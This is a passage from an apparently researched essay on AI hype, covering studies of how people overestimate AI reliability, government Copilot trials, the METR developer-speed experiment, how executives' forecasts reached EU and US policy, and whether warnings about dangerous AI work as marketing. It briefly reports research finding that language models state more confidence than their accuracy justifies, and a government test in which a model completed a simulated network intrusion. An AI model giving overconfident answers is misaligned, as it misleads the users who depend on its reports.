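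Other viewers saw a text that disclosed any remote control or computer-generated footage and explained how to recognise it. The text reduced overestimation by only 1.6 percentage points for conditions and 1.1 points for tasks. When these viewers later watched videos without the text, Nakajima could no longer detect an effect on their beliefs about what robots can do.

Nakajima concludes that undisclosed remote control and computer-generated footage cause people to overestimate robots. They may have a small effect, but more than 40 per cent of answers about conditions were still too optimistic when on-screen text disclosed them. All the participants watched videos, so the experiment can't show what people would have believed without them. A label giving the success rate, such as "worked in 3 of 20 attempts", might help more than an explanation of how the video was made, but Nakajima didn't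 test one.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), 604 people watched either a video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video at all. The companion video changed which mental capacities people attributed to the models. Attributing mental capacities to a model is different from believing it is reliable, but someone who thinks a model understands them may be surprised by its mistakes.

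### How a confident answer affects belief

Buyers also judge reliability from the answers a model gives. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people a model's answers to exam and trivia questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini) are now old, and the researchers chose many questions that were hard for the models. The models answered between 50 and 63 per cent of the questions correctly. On the exam questions, people generally overestimated how likely the answers were to be correct.

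People were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a right answer and a wrong one, a participant would be more confident in the right one about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probabilities a model assigns internally to its possible answers, which users don't normally see, picked out the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes.

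Steyvers and colleagues found that changing the wording of a model's explanations partly helped. People became less confident when an explanation began with a phrase like "I am not sure", and their beliefs became more accurate when the wording matched the model's internal probabilities. But matching the wording this way requires a good estimate of the model's confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) reports that newer models' confidence still exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks, where a customer most needs a warning, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

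A company can lead buyers to overestimate its product's reliability without making any claims about it. For example, if a model writes every refund email in the same confident tone, a shop owner can't tell from the tone which ones to check.

### Wanting AI without thinking it is capable

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) suggests that people's reasons for adopting AI are more complicated than overestimating it. In most of its seven studies, people who knew less about AI were keener to use it. Among 234 American students, willingness to use AI for written assignments was 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale for each additional correct answer on a 25-question test, so a student who got ten more questions right would score about half a point lower.

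In another of the studies, with 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI were more interested in AI products, even though they thought AI was less capable and feared it more. Tully and colleagues attribute the interest to a sense of magic. People who don't know how a program can write a love poem are more impressed when it does. But for tasks that don't seem to require human qualities, people who knew more about AI were keener to use it.

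These findings are correlations, and the researchers did not test whether teaching participants about AI reduced their interest in it. If the explanation is right, an evangelist who shows an audience how a model works might raise their opinion of its capability while making them less excited about it. Tully and colleagues suggest that companies could benefit from emphasising AI's apparent magic. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that this may lead consumers to overestimate what AI can do.

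### Governments try Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook. The Australian government tried it in dozens of agencies in the first half of 2024. In the evaluation by its Digital Transformation Agency, 69 per cent of survey respondents said Copilot made them faster and 61 per cent said it improved their work, but only about a third used it every day.

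The Australian Treasury ran its own evaluation of Copilot with about 200 volunteers and asked them beforehand what they expected. The volunteers used Copilot less, and found it useful for fewer tasks, than they had expected. But the Treasury also calculated that Copilot would pay for itself if it saved a mid-level employee about 13 minutes a week, so the volunteers could have been disappointed by a product that was still worth buying.

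British officials have published both what Copilot users reported and what observers measured. In a trial with 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own pilot of 1,000 licences over the same period in more detail. Seventy-two per cent of users who responded were satisfied. The evaluators also compared performance on a few tasks with and without Copilot. Users were faster and better at summarising and writing, but slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel. They made presentation slides faster but to a lower standard. The department found no firm evidence that the time saved had made it more productive.

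The observed tasks were too few to give precise figures, but they show how satisfied users can misjudge part of a product. An official who writes twenty e-mails for every spreadsheet could be right to like Copilot overall and still trust it too much with spreadsheets.

### The programmers who thought they were faster

The best-known measurement of this kind of mistake comes from an experiment with the AI tools of early 2025, which METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, revisits in an update on its research. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. Beforehand, they predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a margin of error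 from 2 to 39 per cent.

With AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes for a task that would have taken 100 without it. They took 119 and later believed they had taken 80. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted savings of nearly 40 per cent, which was even further off. This roughly fits MacKenzie's idea that people at some distance from the work have fewer doubts, though nobody measured how committed these experts were to AI.

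The slowdown finding is now out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new ones 4 per cent less, though both margins of error included no change. METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger, because the programmers who gained most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid being randomly assigned to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to recruit programmers.

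Even this cautious update soon became a promotional claim. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complains about posts that presented it as proof of an 18 per cent productivity boost. That figure was the estimate for ten people, and it came with a warning that the data were unreliable.

Programmers have some idea of where AI helps them. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the experiment's data and estimated a speedup of 12 per cent on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, against 6 per cent overall. Programmers seem to be better at ranking tasks than at estimating how much time they will save. People also distinguish working faster from achieving more. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with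 AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by only 1.4 to 2 times.

### What do surveys of trust measure?

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asks developers each year how much they trust the accuracy of AI tools' output. In 2025, 46 per cent distrusted it and 33 per cent trusted it, down from 43 per cent in 2024. Only 3 per cent trusted it highly. In the same 2025 survey, 84 per cent were using AI tools or planning to. These results aren't necessarily inconsistent, since a programmer can use a tool that is often wrong if its output is quick to check.

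Google's DORA research programme also surveyed software workers in 2025, with more favourable results. About 30 per cent said they trusted AI-generated code a little or not at all, and nearly half trusted it "somewhat". The scales probably explain much of the difference. Stack Overflow lets people choose distrust, whereas DORA's scale runs from no trust to a great deal. A developer who finds a mistake in every tenth suggestion might choose "somewhat distrust" in Stack Overflow's survey and "somewhat" in DORA's.

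In a survey published in January 2025, the accounting and consulting firm PwC asked more than 4,700 chief executives how much they personally trusted having AI embedded in their company's key processes. About a third had a high degree of trust. The gap between this figure and the 3 per cent of developers who trusted AI output highly does not show that executives are in the certainty trough. The developers were judging the accuracy of individual answers, whereas the executives were judging whole business processes, which may include people who check the answers.

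PwC's figures on profits are more useful because they can be compared with an earlier forecast. In the previous year's survey, 46 per cent of chief executives expected generative AI to increase their company's profits over the next twelve months. A year later, 34 per cent said it had. The two surveys didn't necessarily reach the same companies, and an executive who approved the spending has a reason to report success.

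None of these surveys included a question about the failure rate. It would be better to ask people how many of their last 20 requests to an AI tool came back right without changes. Researchers could then compare the answers with a log of what happened.

### Vendors, enthusiasm or misjudgement?

Buyers may overestimate an AI product because they believed the vendor, were already enthusiastic, or are bad at judging how much it helps them. The experiments with different descriptions show that what people read or hear just before using a system can change their opinion of it. Participants were assigned descriptions at random, so the initial differences are hard to explain otherwise. But researchers wrote the descriptions, and participants had only a few minutes to absorb them, so the results can't show how much of buyers' optimism comes from real vendors.

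In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), the researchers described an imaginary AI system negatively, but people still expected to do better with it. They can't have got that idea from the description. They might have got it from years of advertising and news, or from other AI products that had worked well for them, but a short experiment can't show which.

The clearest misjudgement is among METR's programmers in 2025, who did the work themselves and still wrongly believed that AI had made them faster. Their enthusiasm may have contributed, because people who expect to save time may remember the tasks on which they did. Researchers could test this by showing half of the programmers a log of their own working times. If those programmers then corrected their estimates, the main problem was probably the lack of a record, but if they dismissed the log, it was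 probably enthusiasm.

No experiment described here involved a working evangelist, so none can show whether an evangelist changes beliefs more than a web page with the same information. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by randomly assigning 300 start-up founders to a session with an evangelist, a written guide with the same facts, or nothing, and asking them how many of 100 refund e-mails the model would answer correctly. Suppose the model gets 92 right, and the founders predict 97 after the session, 93 after the guide and 90 with neither. The session would have raised predictions by four points more than the guide, and turned an underestimate into an overestimate. METR's recruiting problems suggest that researchers should do this with newcomers, because people who already rely on AI may refuse to be in the group that goes without.

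## How do company claims reach policymakers?

Officials seldom explain where their beliefs about AI come from, and most of the conversations that might be the source are private. One well-documented exception is a sentence in a speech by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them. A campaign group asked the Commission for the evidence behind the sentence and eventually received an answer.

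### A sentence in a budget speech

The EU plans its spending seven years at a time. At the Annual EU Budget Conference on 20 May 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that these plans were too rigid, because the EU commits 90 per cent of the money at the start and can't know what it will face later. Her first example, before storms and floods, was AI. She said that when officials negotiated the current budget, they thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year."

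Von der Leyen had been more careful three months earlier. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, given in Paris in February, she said, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time." In May, she said "we expect" instead of "some expect".

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), which campaigns on privacy and other rights, formally requested the documents behind the claim. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission took about three months to reply. It attributed the estimate to professional knowledge and scientific literature, and cited four people. Three run companies that sell AI or the chips it needs: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The fourth was the Montreal computer scientist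 Yoshua Bengio.

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the sentence. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) counts 73 signatories from Europe, Britain and North America. A week later, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) put the number at more than 200 in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*. An extract from the letter in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) describes the Commission's sources as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". That passage names the three executives but not Bengio, which makes the Commission's evidence look worse than it was. The signatories also asked the Commission to check companies' claims about AI and seek impartial scientific evidence.

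A Commission spokesperson answered that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* quotes the spokesperson as saying, "We are saying that progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested." The LessWrong post *President of European Commission expects human-level AI* had interpreted the President's speech similarly when she gave it, as a general shift towards earlier dates rather than a precise prediction. That is a reasonable reading of what she meant, but "next year" is a precise date, and the spokesperson neither defended nor withdrew it.

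The Commission's reply to the ICCL led to a further complaint because at least one link in it had come from ChatGPT. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports the Commission's response that its staff use AI in their daily work, always with human oversight. The link also raises the question of whether the speechwriter had the four experts' statements at hand in May or staff looked for support after the ICCL asked. If they did the latter, the reply shows which sources officials considered respectable, not what had originally persuaded them.

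### Was the source sound, and was the forecast right?

Together, the four experts' best-known statements from the period don't support a prediction of "next year". In February 2025 Amodei said that AI might amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Altman had written in January that OpenAI knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, but gave no date. Huang had said in 2024 that AI might pass any human test within five years. Bengio had written in 2023 that superhuman AI was probably between five and twenty years away. They were talking about different things, and only Amodei mentioned 2026, as the early end of a range.

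The executives also had money at stake, which makes their forecasts less informative, though not necessarily false. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI will reach some level next year, and then hears a chief executive predict that it will. If the executive would make this prediction in 90 per cent of cases where it was true and, because optimism attracts investors, in 80 per cent of cases where it was false, the official should raise the estimate only to about 33 per cent. The same prediction from a forecaster who would make it in 80 per cent of true cases and 20 per cent of false ones would justify an estimate of about 63 per cent.

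Commission staff could have cited a survey of 2,778 AI researchers published in January 2024. Their combined answers put the chance that machines would outperform people at every task at 10 per cent by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047. Outperforming people at every task is a much harder test than approaching human reasoning, but the survey would have shown the audience how uncertain specialists were.

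Von der Leyen's forecast still did well. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* reports that the signatories stressed the lack of empirical data supporting predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. In the year she named, an AI model disproved the conjecture that Erdős had made in 1946, so her forecast was, if anything, too modest about mathematics. The signatories' criticism of her method was right, although they were mostly wrong about what was coming. Even when a confident date copied from an interested party proves correct, it doesn't help officials judge which dates to trust next time.

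The budget argument would also have held if AI had needed until 2035 to approach human reasoning. That would still have been fifteen years earlier than officials had assumed, and a fairly good reason to keep some money uncommitted.

### From speeches into policy

The expectation had appeared six weeks before the budget speech in the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), dated 9 April, which sets out how Europe should catch up in AI. Shrishak and Birhane quote its statement that the next generation of models is "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence", which does not specify who expects this.

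The Commission was by then planning "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training very large models, and in Paris von der Leyen had announced €50 billion of public money for AI on top of €150 billion pledged by industry and investors. This resembles the process van Lente described, in which people turn a promise into a requirement. Once officials accept that AGI is the next step, they discuss how many enormous computing centres Europe needs rather than whether it needs them. But European start-ups and scientists wanted more computing power whatever they thought of AGI, and governments wanted to depend less on American suppliers. Nobody can say how much of the money would have gone elsewhere without that sentence.

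Shrishak and Birhane also blame speculation for the Commission's own chatbot, GPT@EC, which the Commission expects to cost about €7 million over three years. This example is weaker because whether a staff chatbot is worth €7 million need not have anything to do with AGI.

The law professor Hannah Ruschemeier (2026) argues in *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* that large technology companies achieve "epistemic capture", meaning that regulators come to depend on them for the knowledge needed to regulate. The companies publish much of the relevant research, universities struggle to keep up, and only a few firms can build the largest models. She sees the results in the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposals from November 2025 that would let developers use sensitive personal data to train AI and would postpone some of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

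Lobbying is not the only explanation for the Commission's proposal to relax the AI Act's rules. The private bodies writing technical standards under the Act missed their August 2025 deadline, and Ruschemeier herself attributes the change partly to geopolitics and shifting political majorities. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* quotes campaign groups who say the Commission adopted the companies' main lobbying messages. The similarity between what companies wanted and what officials proposed is decent evidence that companies influenced policy. It is much weaker evidence that they influenced what officials believe AI can do, since a commissioner could think AI overrated and still relax the rules to please industry.

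By September 2026 von der Leyen was openly citing AI companies as her source. In her annual address to the European Parliament, she called for a slowdown in work on "self-recursive" models, presumably those that help build their successors. According to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026), she said the heads of the leading AI firms had told the Commission it was time to slow down, and that if the developers thought so, "then we should be too."

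Her phrase about pacing the frontier also came from the industry. Stanciuc credits it to an essay that Amodei published on 12 September, but Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July. They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary. Seven weeks later, the Commission's president used the phrase to say that a slowdown was necessary. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, but her account of what "the CEOs" had told her left out the view of Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who had said the day before the speech that competition already gave companies a reason to build safely.

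Still, this was an improvement on 2025, because listeners who know that a claim rests on the opinions of chief executives can look up which ones and find the one who disagreed. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) adds that von der Leyen promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada and Britain, which would give the Commission sources other than chief executives to consult.

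### An American bill and a British test

American legislators have written company executives' predictions into the text of a bill. *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill on 25 March 2026. It would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes broader AI laws. The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Congress), opens with a list of warnings from "leading experts and industry leaders". The first entry is on Musk and lists his wealth of $826.6 billion, his prediction that AI and robots will replace all jobs, and his remark that AI is like "summoning the demon".

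The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section* (2026), also includes Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Amodei gave the figure to the news site Axios in May 2025 as his own estimate. Including it in a bill's list of findings can make one well-informed person's judgment look more solid than it is. Musk's remark about a demon is even older, from a 2014 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

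In this case, the people repeating the companies' claims wanted to restrain the companies. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, quotes Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supporting a slowdown. It includes their conditions: both wanted other countries to slow down too, and Hassabis also wanted other companies to. A US ban on building data centres wouldn't meet those conditions by itself. The quotations show what the sponsors expected to persuade their colleagues, and possibly what the sponsors believe, but they are little evidence of what Congress believes. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the bill (2026) in June.

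After Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried it on a simulated attack on a company's network. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. The institute warned that its simulation had no defenders fighting back, so it couldn't say how the model would do against a well-protected company. British ministers who wrote to business leaders about the threat in April 2026 could therefore rely on a test by people who don't sell the model.

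The European Commission seems to have depended more on Anthropic than the British government did. On 4 May, the economy commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis said that Anthropic had briefed Commission representatives on the model's cyber capabilities and risks, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission is in contact with American artificial intelligence company Anthropic*. Anthropic may have told both the same thing, but only the British government had published its own figure for the model's success rate.

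### Briefings, summits and jobs

No technical evangelists appear in these records. The people who brief officials are usually executives, policy staff or researchers, although some of their work closely resembles an evangelist's. In May 2023, Altman demonstrated ChatGPT to about 60 members of the House of Representatives over dinner, the evening before he testified to the Senate. The guests could see that ChatGPT wrote fluently, but not how often it was wrong. Unlike the programmers at an evangelist's talk, few of them would later build something with it.

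Journalists learned of that dinner because many people attended. Smaller meetings may leave only a date in a register, and outsiders have to request any other details. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* warns that getting those details is becoming harder, partly because EU institutions can presume whole categories of documents to be confidential without examining each one. The ICCL's request might have produced less under such rules.

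Claims made in public testimony are much easier to check than claims made in private meetings. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told senators in 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models, and in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. Anyone can compare the two transcripts and ask what changed, which a legislator who had heard only one of these claims in a private meeting could not do.

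Chief executives also write for the general public. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares essays that Altman and Amodei published in the autumn of 2024. Both men say they are not prophets but go on to predict the future, and both treat AGI as the next stage of history. They acknowledge risks, but within a generally hopeful story in which companies like theirs are indispensable. Barkett notes that a close reading can't show whether the essays persuaded anyone. In the public record, the Commission's reply to the ICCL is about the closest thing to evidence of an official relying on such statements.

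At summits and trade events, politicians address the industry as well as listen to it, so companies are not always the ones doing the persuading. In Paris, von der Leyen told entrepreneurs and investors that what they were showing was "a glimpse of the AI continent we want to become". The Sun Daily's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be ‘strong partners in AI’* (2026) reports that she spoke to G7 leaders and technology executives, including Amodei, at Evian in France in June 2026. A politician who has announced billions for AI in front of such an audience also has a stake in the technology's promise.

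The Next Web's *Europe's biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group* reports that the heads of seven firms, including Airbus, Siemens and the AI developer Mistral, have direct access to von der Leyen. They have publicly called for fewer rules and easier mergers, and only Mistral mainly sells AI models, so the group may influence her views on regulation more than her views on what AI can do.

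National partnerships make governments customers of AI companies. Britain signed non-binding agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind during 2025, and in January 2026 it chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for its public services website. MacKenzie's certainty trough predicts that people who are committed to a technology but don't test it themselves will doubt it least, and a minister who has announced such a partnership is in that position. But the government also learns how the product performs with real users, and it can publish the results, as it did for Copilot.

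People who are famous in one field can gain authority in another. Vassilis Galanos, who studies expectations of AI, examined the warnings that Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates gave between 2014 and 2018. None of the three was an AI researcher, but their statements shaped the public debate and entered policy discussions. Galanos calls this "expanding expertise". Musk's demon warning dates from this period. He now runs an AI company, so he knows far more about AI than he did then and has far more to gain from what people believe about it.

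Company views can also reach policymakers through people who move between industry and government. The Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, once jointly ran the software company SAP. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026) reports that he will suspend his place on boards including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud until his term ends in March 2027. This keeps him out of their decisions during his term, but he may still hold the views he formed there, and he may return. The Commission wanted his perspective because, according to its *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, his experience was "not immediately available to the same extent in the Commission". People also move from government to industry. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded Britain's AI testing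 body, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025.

### What do officials believe?

Few surveys of officials exist, and most cover people with little role in national AI policy. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed about a thousand local officials in the United States in two waves, in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT became widely used. The officials expected benefits such as innovation and harms such as surveillance and misinformation, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Support for regulating AI rose from just over half to almost three-quarters between the waves. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, but the survey can't show whether officials were reacting to the product, to the news about it or to what companies said about it.

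In January 2024, the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, published a survey of 938 people working in schools, health care, social care and the emergency services in Britain. Twenty-two per cent used generative AI at work, and 61 per cent trusted its output. The survey did not cover people who write laws about AI.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to send e-mails about AI policy to more than 7,000 state legislators in the United States. Some e-mails contained a story about AI, some contained expert information, and others were plainer. Legislators engaged with the stories about as much as with the expert information, and more with either than with the plainer e-mails. Opening an e-mail or following a link doesn't show that a legislator believed the content. But if the result also holds for belief, a company with a good story may not need much evidence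 to persuade legislators.

No published survey seems to ask national legislators what they think AI can do, how often they think it fails, and where they got these views. Such a survey would be cheap. Researchers could choose a task, such as answering a constituent's letter about a pension, and ask how many letters out of 100 a current model would get right. They could then compare the answers of legislators who had and had not attended company briefings. Legislators who already like AI may accept more invitations to briefings, so it would help to survey both groups before and after the briefings.

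### Tests that governments run themselves

Von der Leyen had asked for a better source of advice well before the budget speech. In September 2023 she proposed a scientific panel on AI like the one that assesses climate research for the United Nations, according to VOV World's *EU chief wants global expert panel on AI*. In the same speech, she read the European Parliament a one-sentence warning that AI might cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety, which published the warning, lists the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as signatories beside Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, so even this warning mixed independent opinion with the companies'.

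Something similar now exists in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and about a hundred experts write for governments. Its second edition came out in February 2026. The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel to advise the Commission. The ICCL, which later embarrassed von der Leyen, praised the Commission in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) for making freedom from conflicts of interest a condition of membership. The Commission also had independent scientific advisers in 2025. ALLEA's *We Need a New European Institute for AI in Science* describes their advice to commissioners the year before on how scientists should use AI, but nobody had asked them when AI would approach human reasoning.

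A testing body can produce its own evidence instead of only reviewing other people's, as panels do. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Such a steep rise is a reason to expect more from AI. Independent testers aren't necessarily sceptics, and an official who consulted the institute might well have been more impressed than one who had watched a company's video.

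These bodies also depend on the companies. The institute tests unreleased models largely because their developers agree to it, and a developer can decide how much to show it and how far ahead of release. Many of the best testers have worked for an AI company or could earn more at one.

Officials also have good reason to keep listening to the companies. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 was unreleased when OpenAI announced the result. An official who waited for independent researchers to test public products would have been months behind on what AI could do. Ruschemeier worries about capture but accepts that the companies have a real advantage in knowledge.

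Companies have a much greater knowledge advantage over outsiders about what their models can do now than about when future capabilities will arrive. In April 2026, Anthropic knew things about Mythos that no outsider could, and it could prove them by letting somebody else run the model. Nobody can test an executive's claim about what AI will do in 2030 that way. Officials can instead ask for the company's internal forecasts and for what the same executive predicted three years ago. Both requests are easier to make before the government signs a partnership with the company than after.

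## Are warnings about dangerous AI a form of promotion?

AI companies give officials and buyers warnings as well as promises, and both can help promote a product. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too good at finding security flaws to release to the public. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, called this "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to telling people you were about to drop a bomb on them, then offering "a bomb shelter for $100 million".

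Calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. A bank manager who hears that a model could break into the bank's computers will probably assume that it can also write the bank's letters. A company that would seem boastful if it advertised this power seems responsible when it warns about it, and journalists, campaigners and politicians repeat the warning without being paid.

A warning about dangerous AI raises three separate questions: whether it makes a product look more powerful, whether the speaker intends that, and whether the warning is true. People who argue about these warnings often answer one question and assume they have settled the others.

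### How fear can help a seller

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) summarises his argument that critics often hype the technologies they criticise, which makes the dangers look bigger. A critic who accepts everything a vendor claims and then calls it terrifying makes those claims more credible, because the support comes from an apparent opponent. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast page featuring Vinsel, more bluntly describes the claim that a technology could ruin us all as "what people tell you when they're selling something".

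The argument that warnings promote AI is most convincing for products that don't work. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies it to emotion AI, software that supposedly detects what people feel. If campaigners object that the police could use it to read the mood of a protest, they concede that it can read moods. They might win a ban on its use at protests but help its makers sell it to employers for judging job applicants. A better objection is that the software doesn't do what its makers claim.

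However, a critic who repeats a true claim about a product isn't exaggerating. Nobody can fairly accuse the product's critics of criti-hype until someone has found out what it can do.

Brown made a related point about biotechnology in 2003. He called risk and opportunity the "flip sides" of exaggerated expectations and thought each inflated the other. Someone who wrongly believes that genes determine most of a person's character, for example, will overestimate the chances of both miraculous cures and made-to-order children.

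Bareis found that prominent figures who predicted an apocalypse and those who predicted something close to salvation both supported a story in which ChatGPT was a step towards superintelligence. In March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bareis points out that no company paused, and he thinks the letter drew attention away from more mundane questions, such as who owns the models and the data.

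Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that if humanity's survival depends on who builds advanced AI, investing in the right company becomes an ethical duty instead of a gamble. On this account, the danger is also too far in the future for anyone to check, so it can keep attracting money for years.

These arguments explain how fear could help a seller, but there is little evidence that it does. In the chatbot experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, people who had heard that the chatbot was manipulative trusted it less. Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI feared it more and were keener to use it, but they also thought it was less capable, which weakens the finding as support for the charge. The officials who promoted nanotechnology treated Eric Drexler's idea of runaway machines as a liability. Fear seems to help some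 sellers and hurt others, and nobody appears to have tested whether buyers think more highly of a model when told that its maker is holding it back.

### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

Warnings about dangerous AI are decades older than OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and added that they would need to be docile enough to tell us how to control them.

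Many people who now give such warnings don't sell AI either. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the risks. Fortune reported that Yoshua Bengio, an academic, responded to Mythos by calling for urgent international cooperation. Professors do gain attention and influence from alarming predictions, as a sceptic might point out, but scholars of hype also gain attention from hype, and it would be odd to dismiss their work for that reason.

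A warning can help a seller and still be true. A locksmith who says your lock is easy to pick may want to sell you a better one, but you can test the claim by asking for a demonstration.

Altman's record supports both sides. In February 2015, when he had no AI company to advertise, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". But ten months later he helped found OpenAI, and the belief that somebody careful should build such a machine first is the kind of reasoning that Belsunces Gonçalves distrusts.

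California's SB 1047 was an early test of whether the companies would accept costs to match their warnings. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks, and made the developers liable for some of the harm. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence warning about extinction, helped write the bill. Bareis notes that large technology companies lobbied against it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the warning, was among the opponents. Anthropic said, after amendments, that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The episode makes it hard to see the campaigners as advertisers for the industry, but it supports that charge against companies that warned of extinction and then opposed liability for much smaller catastrophes.

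Frightening the public can harm the companies too. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports that, according to a criminal complaint, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and then threatened to kill everyone at OpenAI's headquarters. Altman asked people to tone down the debate, and the column raises the question of who had inflamed it. After such an attack, an executive would have good reason to stop frightening people whether he had believed his warnings or used them only as a sales technique.

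### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several fairly coherent paragraphs. It published only the smallest version, about a twelfth the size of the full model, because it worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. Newspapers left out this uncertainty and reported that the model was too dangerous to release. Several researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

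OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By August, two graduate students had built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of computing. In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version, so holding back the full version had protected people from very little.

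OpenAI had nothing to sell when it warned about GPT-2 in February 2019, but it would soon need a great deal of money. It created a profit-making arm in March, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. The publicity probably helped. OpenAI's actions in November are harder to explain as promotion. It looked for the harm it had predicted, reported that it hadn't found much, and gave the model away, which a company trying to keep its product mysterious would not have done.

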